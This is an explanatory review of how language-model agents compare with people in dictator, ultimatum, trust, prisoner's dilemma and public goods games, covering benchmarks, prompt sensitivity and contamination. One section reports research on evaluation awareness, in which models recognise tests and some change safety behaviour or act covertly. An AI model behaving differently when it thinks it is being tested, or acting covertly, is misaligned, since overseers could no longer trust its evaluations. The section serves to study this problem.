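# Missing social instincts in large language models: fairness, reciprocity and punishment in multi-agent tests

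## Which human social instincts are in question, and which games reveal them?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast body of it. A language-model agent is such a model set up to act step by step towards a goal, by sending messages, using software or making moves in a game. Developers increasingly put several agents together, so each agent's result depends on what the others do.

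People face the same kind of dependence every day. They share with strangers, return favours and spend their own money to punish cheats, which narrow self-interest would not lead them to do. Economists have measured these habits for about forty years with small games played for cash, and researchers now give the same games to language models. The human results vary more than their use as a yardstick might suggest.

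A *social norm* is a shared expectation about behaviour that people uphold by approving of those who follow it and disapproving of or penalising those who do not. *Fairness* is a concern for how a division treats everyone involved, not only for one's own share. Experimenters usually measure it against an equal split, though people can disagree about what is fair. *Direct reciprocity* means helping those who helped you, and *indirect reciprocity* means helping those known to have helped others, as when a villager lends tools to a newcomer with a reputation for generosity. *Costly punishment* means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. Economists call it *third-party punishment* when the punisher is an observer whom the offence did not harm. In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) gave the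 name "strong reciprocity" to a tendency they found in many people to cooperate if treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate.

"Instinct" can mean an innate drive produced by natural selection, a fast default that precedes deliberation, or simply a stable pattern of behaviour, whatever its cause. Psychologists dispute whether human cooperation is a fast default. Games record only moves and payoffs, so they can show only a stable pattern. A language model's "missing social instinct" is therefore a pattern that people reliably display in these games and the model does not. This definition does not depend on the internal processes of either people or models.

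### Dividing a sum of money

In most of the experiments, strangers play for real money without ever learning each other's identity, and the instructions avoid loaded words such as "cheat" or "fair". Economists then compare the results with how a purely selfish person would play, meaning someone who wants as much money as possible and expects everyone else to want the same.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments and found that dictators give away about 28% of the stake on average. About 36% give nothing, so those who do give hand over about 44% on average. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran the analysis in 2014 and found Engel's conclusions robust with one exception: dictators give less when the rules also allow them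 to take money from the other player. Some apparent generosity may therefore be a reluctance to choose the meanest option available.

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, both are paid accordingly. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a selfish proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount possible. Reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers, all from games played for real money. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers.

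Rejecting an offer is the simplest form of costly punishment. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to take 80 away from the proposer. Raising the stakes has little effect on what proposers offer. The share offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest sum in the data and the largest, which was 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head. Responders, however, rejected less often when the sums were larger.

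A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer 40% because they like fairness, because they fear a refusal, or both. The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, so the difference between the average offers in the two games (28% in the dictator game and 40% in the ultimatum game) gives a rough idea of how much of the offer is prudence. The estimate is rough because the two averages come from different people in different laboratories. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard et al., 2021) applies the same logic to 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results. If fairness alone moved people, offers in the two games should not differ. An offer of half in the ultimatum game therefore does not establish that fairness motivates a language model.

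### Trusting and cooperating

In the original version of the *trust game*, a sender and a receiver each start with 10 dollars. The sender may pass any part of the 10 dollars to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. No contract binds either player. A selfish receiver keeps everything, so a selfish sender sends nothing, and both miss the gain from tripling.

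Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) is a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Senders in these games give away half of their endowment on average. Receivers return 37% of what they have available, according to Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026). That paper uses the meta-analysis to supply *human anchors*, which are published human results, with their sources, against which researchers compare a model's behaviour. When the amount sent is tripled, a 37% return gives the sender back about 1.1 dollars for every dollar sent, so people send half of their endowment even though the average gain is small.

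The spread around that average is wide. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis with 84 replications, the average amount sent was 31% in one study and 76% in another, and differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variation. For example, studies differ in whether receivers get an endowment of their own. They got none in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, and senders in its two experiments passed on only 29% and 38%. Individual choices also cluster at half and at everything. *The determinants of trust*, based on large representative samples in six countries, reports that 40% of senders passed on exactly half, 28% passed on everything and only 5% sent nothing, so a model that always sent half would match the human average but behave like a minority of people.

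Senders and receivers may also act on different motives. Work that Johnson and Mislin review links sending mostly to expecting something back, and returning partly to wanting to reciprocate and partly to kindness that does not depend on what the other person did.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Bin Tareaf uses, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet if both defect, both do worse than if both had cooperated. This is the simplest *social dilemma*, a situation in which each member gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. *Defection* is the selfish choice in a social dilemma,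 and a *defector* is someone who makes it.

Repeating a game allows direct reciprocity, because a player can respond to a partner's earlier defection. Selfish players are still predicted to defect in every round if they know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in the final round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. People still cooperate some of the time, but their cooperation declines over the rounds, and defection rises in the last one. Published averages vary so much between studies that Bin Tareaf uses a range of cooperation rates as the reference point instead of a single figure.

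### Sharing a common pool

The *public goods game* extends the dilemma to a group. Players contribute to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whoever contributed. The standard form, which Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used and many tests of language models copy, has four players with 20 points each per round. Every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each of the four, so that a player's payoff is

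20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A contributed point costs its owner 1 and brings the same owner back 0.4, a loss of 0.6. For the group it is worth 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, a gain of 0.6. The consequences for a round look like this:

| What the four players do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – |
| Three contribute 20, one contributes nothing | 24 | 44 |
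| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

A defector in this game is called a *free-rider*, a player who contributes nothing but takes a share of the pool. Free-riding earns 44 instead of 32 when the others contribute. It earns more than contributing whatever the others do, so a selfish player never contributes.

People contribute about half of their endowment at first and less in later rounds. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which first-round contributions averaged 40 to 60% of the endowment and 73% of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. Their own participants were contributing 3.2 of 20 points (16%) by the end when the same four people stayed together for ten rounds, and 1.9 points (just under 10%) when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round.

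The best-supported explanation for the decline is *conditional cooperation*, which means contributing more when others contribute more and less when they contribute less, rather than selfish people slowly working out the game. In 2001, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half gave more when the others gave more, and roughly a third gave nothing whatever the others gave. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) traced the decline to many people wanting to contribute a little less than others do. For example, if everyone starts by giving 10 points and then gives nine tenths of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall below 4 by the tenth round, even though nobody in the group is a committed free-rider.

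We therefore learn more about people from how their contributions change across rounds than from the amount they contribute in any one round. A group that contributes half in every round matches human players in round one but lacks the mechanism that changes their contributions afterwards.

### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the game. After each round, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. Assigning one point to a player cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

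In the example above, the lone free-rider has 44 tokens. If each of the three contributors assigns one punishment point, the free-rider loses 30% and ends with 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Each contributor pays one token to punish and ends with 23 instead of 24, but a contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two saves that token. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models in a related game, calls this a second-order dilemma, because everyone gains when free-riders are held in check but would rather somebody else paid for it. A selfish player who will not meet the others again never punishes. Selfish free-riders know this, so the punishment stage should have no effect.

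It changed a great deal. The participants were 112 University of Zurich students from many fields other than economics. They played ten rounds with the punishment stage and ten without it.

| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
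| New group each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of participants contributed their whole endowment in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. The order of the two conditions does not explain the difference, because contributions immediately rose when Fehr and Gächter introduced the punishment stage halfway through a session and immediately fell when they removed it.

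The design also rules out most strategic reasons for punishing. Even in the fixed groups, the computer shuffled the order in which it displayed the others' contributions, so nobody could track one person across rounds, build a reputation or retaliate against a particular person for an earlier round. In the reshuffled groups, a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same three people in the next round. People still paid to punish under both conditions. Fehr and Gächter's later *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) argues that this willingness is key to explaining why people cooperate with unrelated strangers they will never meet again.

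Players in Zurich punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell short. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points, losing about two thirds of the round's earnings. The punished players seem to have understood why, since 89% of the penalties in the fixed groups on people who had held something back were followed by a larger contribution in the next round. The average increase was 4.6 tokens. In the early rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it, because punishing cost both the punisher and the target money. By the last round, groups with punishment earned more, by about 20% in the fixed groups and about 10% in the reshuffled ones.

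A few penalties fell on people who had contributed more than average. Punishing contributors rather than free-riders is called *antisocial punishment*. Participants' questionnaire answers suggested several causes. Some penalties were mistakes, and some came from very high contributors who thought even an above-average contribution was too small. Other players wanted to finish ahead of everyone else, retaliated against cooperators they suspected of having punished them, or punished first because they expected to be punished. In Zurich, these penalties were light and followed no pattern.

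People seem to come to accept sanctions when they have a choice. Gürerk and colleagues (2006) let participants choose each round between a group that could reward and punish its members and one that could not. Many preferred the group without sanctions at first but moved later, and 92.9% were in the group with sanctions in the final rounds, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report.

### Differences between societies

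Nearly all the figures so far come from narrow samples, very often of students. Of the 75 ultimatum game results that Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, 64% came from groups made up mainly of economics or business students, and 28 came from the United States.

In the studies Oosterbeek and colleagues collected, the average offer ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 participants in Japan. These groups were small and played for different sums, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries. Comparisons between countries have also conflicted, with one study finding higher offers in the United States than in Japan and another finding the reverse. Each study usually recruits in a single city, so its results can't separate national differences from differences between cities. Across the whole collection, Oosterbeek and colleagues found regional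 differences in how responders behave but not in what proposers offer. Standard measures of national culture explained almost none of the differences in responders' behavior.

Trust is also similar across countries in some ways and different in others. *The determinants of trust* found only moderate differences in the average amount sent across six countries, but 17% of Japanese senders sent a tenth of their money or less, compared with 6% of senders in the other countries. Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis found that people send less in trust games played in Africa than in those played in North America.

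Stronger evidence comes from projects that used the same protocol in many communities. Henrich (2004) describes experiments in small-scale societies, which all played the ultimatum game and some of which also played the dictator and public goods games. Behaviour differed between societies, and the differences correlated with how people deal with one another in everyday life. This is consistent with players bringing their community's norms into the experiment, although a correlation across a small number of societies cannot prove it. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich et al., 2006) reports a later round, which tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. They played the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who shared too little. People in every population were willing to pay to punish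 to some extent, but the amount of punishment varied widely.

The sharpest contrast with Zurich is in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who contribute a lot. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game with 16 comparable participant pools around the world. Their design was close to the Zurich one, with fixed groups of four, ten rounds, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Teo (2026) has since reused it for language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In some pools people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some pools this was enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment had brought in Zurich.

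So there is no single human standard, and populations differ most in the behaviour that is hardest to predict from selfishness. It is fairly safe to say that people in many countries offer around 40% in the ultimatum game, but a claim about how humans punish has to specify which population it describes. Bin Tareaf's human reference point for punishment comes only from the Zurich experiment. A model that penalised generous players would look abnormal compared with those students, but fairly ordinary compared with some of the participants in the 2008 study.

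## How are models compared with people, and what can distort the comparison?

A language model cannot come to a laboratory or take money home, so researchers have to turn the whole experiment into text. They decide how to word the rules, how much of the past each player sees and what to do with a garbled answer, and any of these decisions can change the result. SILICA, a set of games that Bin Tareaf released in August 2026, tests some of these decisions as well as the models. It has five environments: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game with and without punishment, a group of one-shot bargaining games (ultimatum, dictator and trust), a number game called the 11–20 game, and a naming game in which agents try to settle on a shared word. Twelve *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, played them in 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card.

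### From rules to choices

In SILICA's prisoner's dilemma, a program writes a *prompt*, the text a model receives before it answers. The prompt describes the player in a sentence (the *persona*), explains the payoffs and lists the two actions. Two copies of the same model each receive a prompt and reply with one action in a fixed format, without seeing the other's choice. The program calculates the points from both replies and adds the round to a table of past results, which it includes in the next prompt. The run ends after ten rounds.

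That table is the only memory the players have, and SILICA's standard version covers only the last five rounds. A player may therefore ignore an early defection because the prompt no longer shows it. The way a program interprets replies can also distort a result. In the naming game, SILICA's program at first replaced any unreadable reply with the first name on the list, which could make agents look better coordinated than they were.

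Bin Tareaf ran the standard version of each repeated game 30 times with nearly every model. The runs differ because a model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. The same model produces all 30 runs, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 30 people. The models also played for points that were only numbers in a text, whereas most of the human participants played for cash.

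### What counts as a match

The simplest comparison is between a model's average and the human average, but, as the trust game showed, few people may behave like the average. In the "beauty contest", each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins. People choose 36.7 on average, but their choices cluster between about 22 and 33, with a smaller cluster around 50 and above. A model that always answered 37 would match the average but fall between the two clusters. Teo tested the Qwen 2.5 family in this game, and the largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature.

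In Teo's experiments, raising the temperature spread a model's answers more widely around one typical answer but did not reproduce human variation, which arises because different people reason differently. Mixing differently configured models worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

For the public goods game, Teo compared the whole distribution of model contributions with data from 96 participants in St. Gallen. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference, across all possible contributions, between the share of people and the share of model players who gave that much or less. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It averaged between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size, so the model players were far from the human distribution even where their averages looked reasonable.

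SILICA's 11–20 game also compares models with the whole distribution of human choices. Two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player whose request is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra points. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 beats a player who asks for 20, 18 beats a player who asks for 19, and so on, so the request roughly shows how many steps ahead a player thinks. People most often choose 17. Bin Tareaf measured how far the model's choices would have to move, on average, to reproduce the human distribution. The distance was about 5.7 points for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion *parameters* (the numbers adjusted during training), and about 0.6 points for Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion.

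A model can also match people's contributions in the first round but not show their usual decline afterwards. The St. Gallen participants lowered their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while contributions from Teo's models rose slightly on average at every model size. In SILICA, eight of eleven models matched the human average in the first round of the public goods game, but none did in the last.

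A model "matched" people here only if it passed an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data are precise enough to rule out any difference large enough to matter. This is stricter than the "no significant difference" that researchers often report, which a small or noisy experiment can easily produce. The researcher first chooses a margin, which sets how large a difference must be to matter. For ultimatum offers, the human benchmark is 40% of the sum, and Bin Tareaf's margin is five percentage points either way. A model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for its average offer, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data, lies entirely between 35% and 45%.

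Two invented results show the difference:

| Average offer | 90% interval | Significantly different from 40%? | Equivalent to 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 33% to 53% | No | No |
| 42% | 41% to 43% | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment is too imprecise to show anything much. The second detects a real difference and also shows that it is small.

Bin Tareaf set the margins at five points for ultimatum offers and dictator giving, seven for the trust game and ten for public goods contributions, and posted them publicly about three hours before the first recorded run. Fixing margins in advance prevents a researcher from widening one until a favoured model passes, but the margins may still be poorly chosen. In the public goods game, Qwen2.5-7B passed despite contributing 40% of its endowment in the first round, ten points below the human anchor. Qwen3-14B also passed, although it contributed half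 with almost no variation between runs.

### Changing the prompt but not the game

A model's stable tendency to cooperate should persist when the layout of the prompt changes. Bin Tareaf altered one feature at a time and compared the results with those from the standard version. Some changes only presented the same information differently, while others changed what the agents were told.

| Kind of change | Examples | Comparisons in which behaviour shifted significantly |
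|---|---|---|
| Same information, presented differently | Persona as a table; past rounds as prose; actions listed in the opposite order | 8 of 71 |
| Different content | Selfish or prosocial persona; moral wording; an instruction to reason step by step; larger group | 56 of 111 |

Sensitivity to content is often reasonable, because a player told to look after itself should act differently. The eight shifts in the first row are harder to defend. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, from 85% of rounds to about 27%. The same swap cut Llama-3.1's cooperation by 40 points.

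The count of 8 in 71 is only a rough guide to how common such effects are. Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same value, so a model that cooperated in every round under both layouts is not included among the stable results. But most altered versions had only ten runs per model, too few to detect small shifts reliably.

Larger commercial models can be just as sensitive to prompt layout. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-5.2 a strategic, payoff-maximising persona, written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. Over 30 runs of each version, the copies given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-v3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed past rounds usually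 moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by less than 10 points. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek, or only the display of past rounds, would have concluded that layout hardly matters.

Other experiments found less sensitivity to the prompt. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), behaviour in a sequential social dilemma depended more on the choice of model than on the type of prompt. This stability is only partly reassuring, because most of the models tested did not respond to a change in the game either. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B nearly always made the same move, the one that game theory predicts for selfish players.

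Some prompts steer agents towards the result that the experiment is supposed to discover. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, September 2026 version) reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers. One simulation, of how false news spreads, included an instruction for agents to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. The paper reran the simulation without that instruction, and the share of agents who believed the false news fell from 56% to 33%. Six language models classified about half of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected behaviour. That figure is approximate because the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones on a sample of 33 simulations.

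### Repeating an experiment from memory

The games in these tests are famous, and language models' training text includes many descriptions of them and of how people played. A model may therefore repeat an experiment described in that text instead of responding to the situation. This possibility is called *contamination*. For example, a model that offers 40% in the ultimatum game might be acting on something like a sense of fairness, or it might be completing a familiar description of the game.

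Models usually recognise the games. *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from the simulations it reviewed and asked them to work out what each one was studying. They were right in 65% of cases overall, 91% for public goods and shared-resource games, and 95% for ultimatum and dictator games. Models from about a year earlier were right in 51% of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different selection of papers.

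A model that can name an experiment when asked may not rely on that knowledge while playing. Bin Tareaf put a similar question to SILICA's models outside the games, and their answers predicted none of the behaviour he measured. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports evidence that suggests recognition does affect behaviour, from a simulation of friendships and enmities. According to a theory from the 1940s, groups of three settle into "balanced" patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, 61% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. The share was 34% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. The redesign also gave the agents more varied personas, so recognition may not explain the whole drop.

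A more direct check is to change the payoffs so that repeating a remembered pattern and acting in self-interest lead to different choices. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A player who follows the payoffs should refuse 37 and accept 45, while one who repeats the pattern usually reported for people, who tend to refuse offers below about a third, would accept both.

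The two explanations differ only for offers between about 30 and 40, since both predict refusal below that range and acceptance above it. In the original design, the same model made the offers and answered them, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, with twenty games at each offer, and found the *threshold* at which each model switched from refusing to accepting. He then compared the thresholds under the ordinary and new payoffs.

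| Threshold when rejection paid 40 points | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Where the payoffs put it | 1 |
| Moved towards that point but fell short | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, but near the usual human value | 1 |
| No threshold found | 3 |

The successful model was R1-Distill, the only *reasoning model* (one trained to write out extended reasoning before it answers) in the group. It refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-32B is an example of a model using a remembered threshold. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but under the new payoffs it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than refusing would have. It also seemed to follow a script in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always paid more. It never defected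 in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds, as people often do in the ordinary game.

Most of the other failures look more like a lack of any response to the payoffs than like memory. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, taking 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. An average rejection rate hides these differences, because a model can score well under the new payoffs by refusing nearly everything. The test also has no human comparison group. Some people might refuse 45 because they resent getting less than half, so the test can show that a model follows the payoffs but not that it behaves like a person.

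### How strong a claim the results support

Bin Tareaf grades claims about model behaviour at three levels. A claim is *exploratory* if it holds for at least one model in the standard version of a game. It is *robust* if the direction of the effect also survives at least 80% of the prompt changes in three or more model families and does not reverse when the payoffs change. It is *transferable* to people if, in addition, the models pass the equivalence test and the records of play show a mechanism like the human one. None of SILICA's findings is transferable. The finding that agents settle on a shared name in the naming game is robust, with support from three model families, the minimum required. The other findings are exploratory. Bin Tareaf did not include these levels in the plan he posted beforehand, so they deserve less weight than the margins.

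SILICA is a preprint by a single author, who notes that no independent analyst has reviewed the code. The largest model it tested has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about *frontier models*, the most capable systems available at a given time. The apparent advantage of reasoning in the ultimatum test depends on a single unusual model, R1-Distill, which is small and was trained to imitate a larger one. It completed only part of the tests, with three standard runs in each one-shot game instead of six.

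The most useful lesson from SILICA may be that planned checks can miss a problem with the test itself. Bin Tareaf first concluded that agents in the naming game agreed instantly because they were repeating a known result. When he then gave each agent the names in a different order, agreement took longer and involved some real negotiation. None of the planned prompt changes would have revealed this effect of name order.

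### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that somebody is testing it, whether or not it knows the particular experiment. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that tests are informative only if models behave in them much as they do in ordinary use, which isn't the case if they respond to signs of a test. A payoff table and ten numbered rounds could be such signs, since they are unlike normal office work. A model might share generously in such a game because the prompt resembles an ethics exam, then bargain hard when it buys supplies for a company.

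Current models are good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI conversations came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored well above chance.

It is much less clear whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that artificially raising or lowering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight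 models and found small effects at most. According to research described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a good score on *EvalDetectBench* does not show that a model behaves differently when tested. Even so, one outside organisation declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

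These experiments mostly concern safety tests, so their relevance to economic games is an inference. People in a laboratory also know that they are in an experiment, and many of the participants behind the human baseline for the ultimatum game studied economics or business, so some had probably met the game in class. If a model recognizes a test, that weakens predictions about how it will act at work more than it weakens comparisons with people in a laboratory.

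### Why researchers still use games

Games have a large advantage over more realistic tests because the experimenter knows the exact payoff of each choice and can change one number at a time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used 38 games with stated payoffs and predictions for selfish players. Three of them are prisoner's dilemmas that differ only in whether a lone defector earns 5, 6 or 7 points. If cooperation changes between them, the obvious explanation is the temptation to defect. In a simulated office, a model might fail to share information because it is selfish, misunderstood the task or lost track of a message, and the record may not show which.

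Games are also easier to repeat with models than with people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human experiments require recruitment, payment and scheduling, while models can play many identical rounds. Repetition makes it possible to check for the distortions described above. Ye and colleagues therefore do not recommend abandoning such simulations. They argue that every empirical method is sensitive to its design and that other fields have developed routine checks for this sensitivity. In their view, a claim about "language-model agents" in general needs evidence from several frontier models, and a claim meant to guide policy needs more checking than one that only suggests a hypothesis.

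Much of the criticism also concerns using models as substitutes for human participants. People studying how the models themselves behave can treat sensitivity to layout as a finding. If a bulleted list can remove most of an agent's cooperation, that matters to anyone who plans to let it work with others.

The best evidence that games measure something useful comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). In this study, 41 open-weight models played six games. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behaviour in the games predicted the quality of the reports, even when the researchers controlled for model size and scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. Using an alternative prompt for the games did not change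 the results.

The clearest predictor of report quality was how models played a game in which players draw on a shared pool to improve their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output. Models that took more from the pool wrote worse reports by all three measures. An increase of one standard deviation in withdrawals went with a drop of 0.23 in completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.02 in accuracy. Kumar and colleagues call this a predictive association, because an unmeasured ability could improve both game play and reports. The individual results are also less certain than the overall pattern, because there were eleven measures for each of only 41 models.

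Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game did not always work better in teams. Their reports were less accurate and less complete, but scored higher on a separate quality measure that rewarded features such as statistical tests and references to other teams' work.

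## Are models fair and cooperative in a single encounter?

When two players meet only once, neither can return a favour or take revenge later. One-shot games are therefore the most direct test of the claim that language models lack a sense of fairness. The claim is mostly wrong when it comes to dividing money, because many models give away more than people do. Results are much less consistent when a model has to cooperate with someone who could exploit it.

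### Dividing money

In a 2026 study, researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm, Russia, gave the dictator game to ten models from the United States, China and Russia. The study appeared in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*, and the news site Rambler summarised it. The models gave 41 to 68% more than human dictators. Humans give about 28 to 30% of the stake on average, so the models would have given roughly 39 to 50%.

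In a second version of the game, dictators could also take money from the other player. The models took money 29% less often than people, and took smaller amounts when they did. GPT-4-mini and Qwen were the most generous, while Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA came closest to human behaviour. Rambler mostly names model families rather than versions, so the ranking may not hold for current releases.

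In Engel's figures, many people keep everything, while those who share give nearly half, about as much as the models. The models may therefore resemble the people who share, with few or none keeping everything. This would make them different from humans, but it would hardly mean that they lack fairness.

SILICA's results need the same careful reading. None of its twelve models matched the average human giving in the dictator game, but Bin Tareaf reports only that count, so it is unclear whether the models gave more or less than people. His results for the ultimatum game do show the direction, and only one model matched the human benchmark of 40%.

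| Average ultimatum offer | Models |
|---|---|
| 60% | Qwen2.5-7B |
| 47% to 51% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Phi-3, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| 40% | Qwen2.5-14B |
| 20% to 22% | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, R1-Distill |

Eight of the eleven models that missed the benchmark offered more than people do. The other three made offers that human responders would often refuse. Qwen3-8B comes closest to the selfish prediction, since it offered little and accepted everything. Gemma-2 is harder to interpret because no single standard of fairness would produce its choices in both roles. It offered 22% as proposer, but as responder it refused nearly every offer in a range that went up to an equal split.

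A model that splits money equally might want equal outcomes, or it might just have learned that "half" is the usual answer. In the ordinary dictator game, it would give half in either case. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version of the game that could separate these explanations. The dictator has 100 dollars, and the other player receives four dollars for every dollar given up. A dictator who wants equal outcomes gives 20, which leaves both players with 80. One who gives half out of habit keeps 50, and the other player gets 200. One who wants the largest total gives everything.

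*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023, later revised) examined eight GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models, now several generations old, and found that most did not act purely out of self-interest. References to altruism, fairness and cooperation in the reasoning a model wrote before choosing made generous choices more likely, while references to self-interest and competition made them less likely. Larger GPT and Mistral models were less self-interested than smaller ones, but the LLaMA models showed the opposite trend, so greater capability does not reliably make models more or less generous.

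The Perm researchers found a similar link between words and choices. The link does not establish a motive, because the same model produces both the explanation and the choice. Petr Parshakov, who led the project, prefers to say that the behaviour looks altruistic, because he thinks the models have no preferences or emotions of their own.

### Trusting a stranger, with and without a persona

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested trust with the chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini). They typed the games into the chatbots' websites between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe old models. The sender and receiver each started with 12 points, and the sender could give the receiver 0, 4, 8 or 12 of their own.

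The chatbots sent amounts similar to those people sent, but differed more from people in how much they returned. None played as a selfish player is predicted to, even when the prompt told it to play selfishly. The human comparison is narrow because it uses 82 women from an experiment on the effects of testosterone, some of whom had received the hormone. Each chatbot also played 30 games against itself in a single request, so the 600 to 700 games per condition were not independent.

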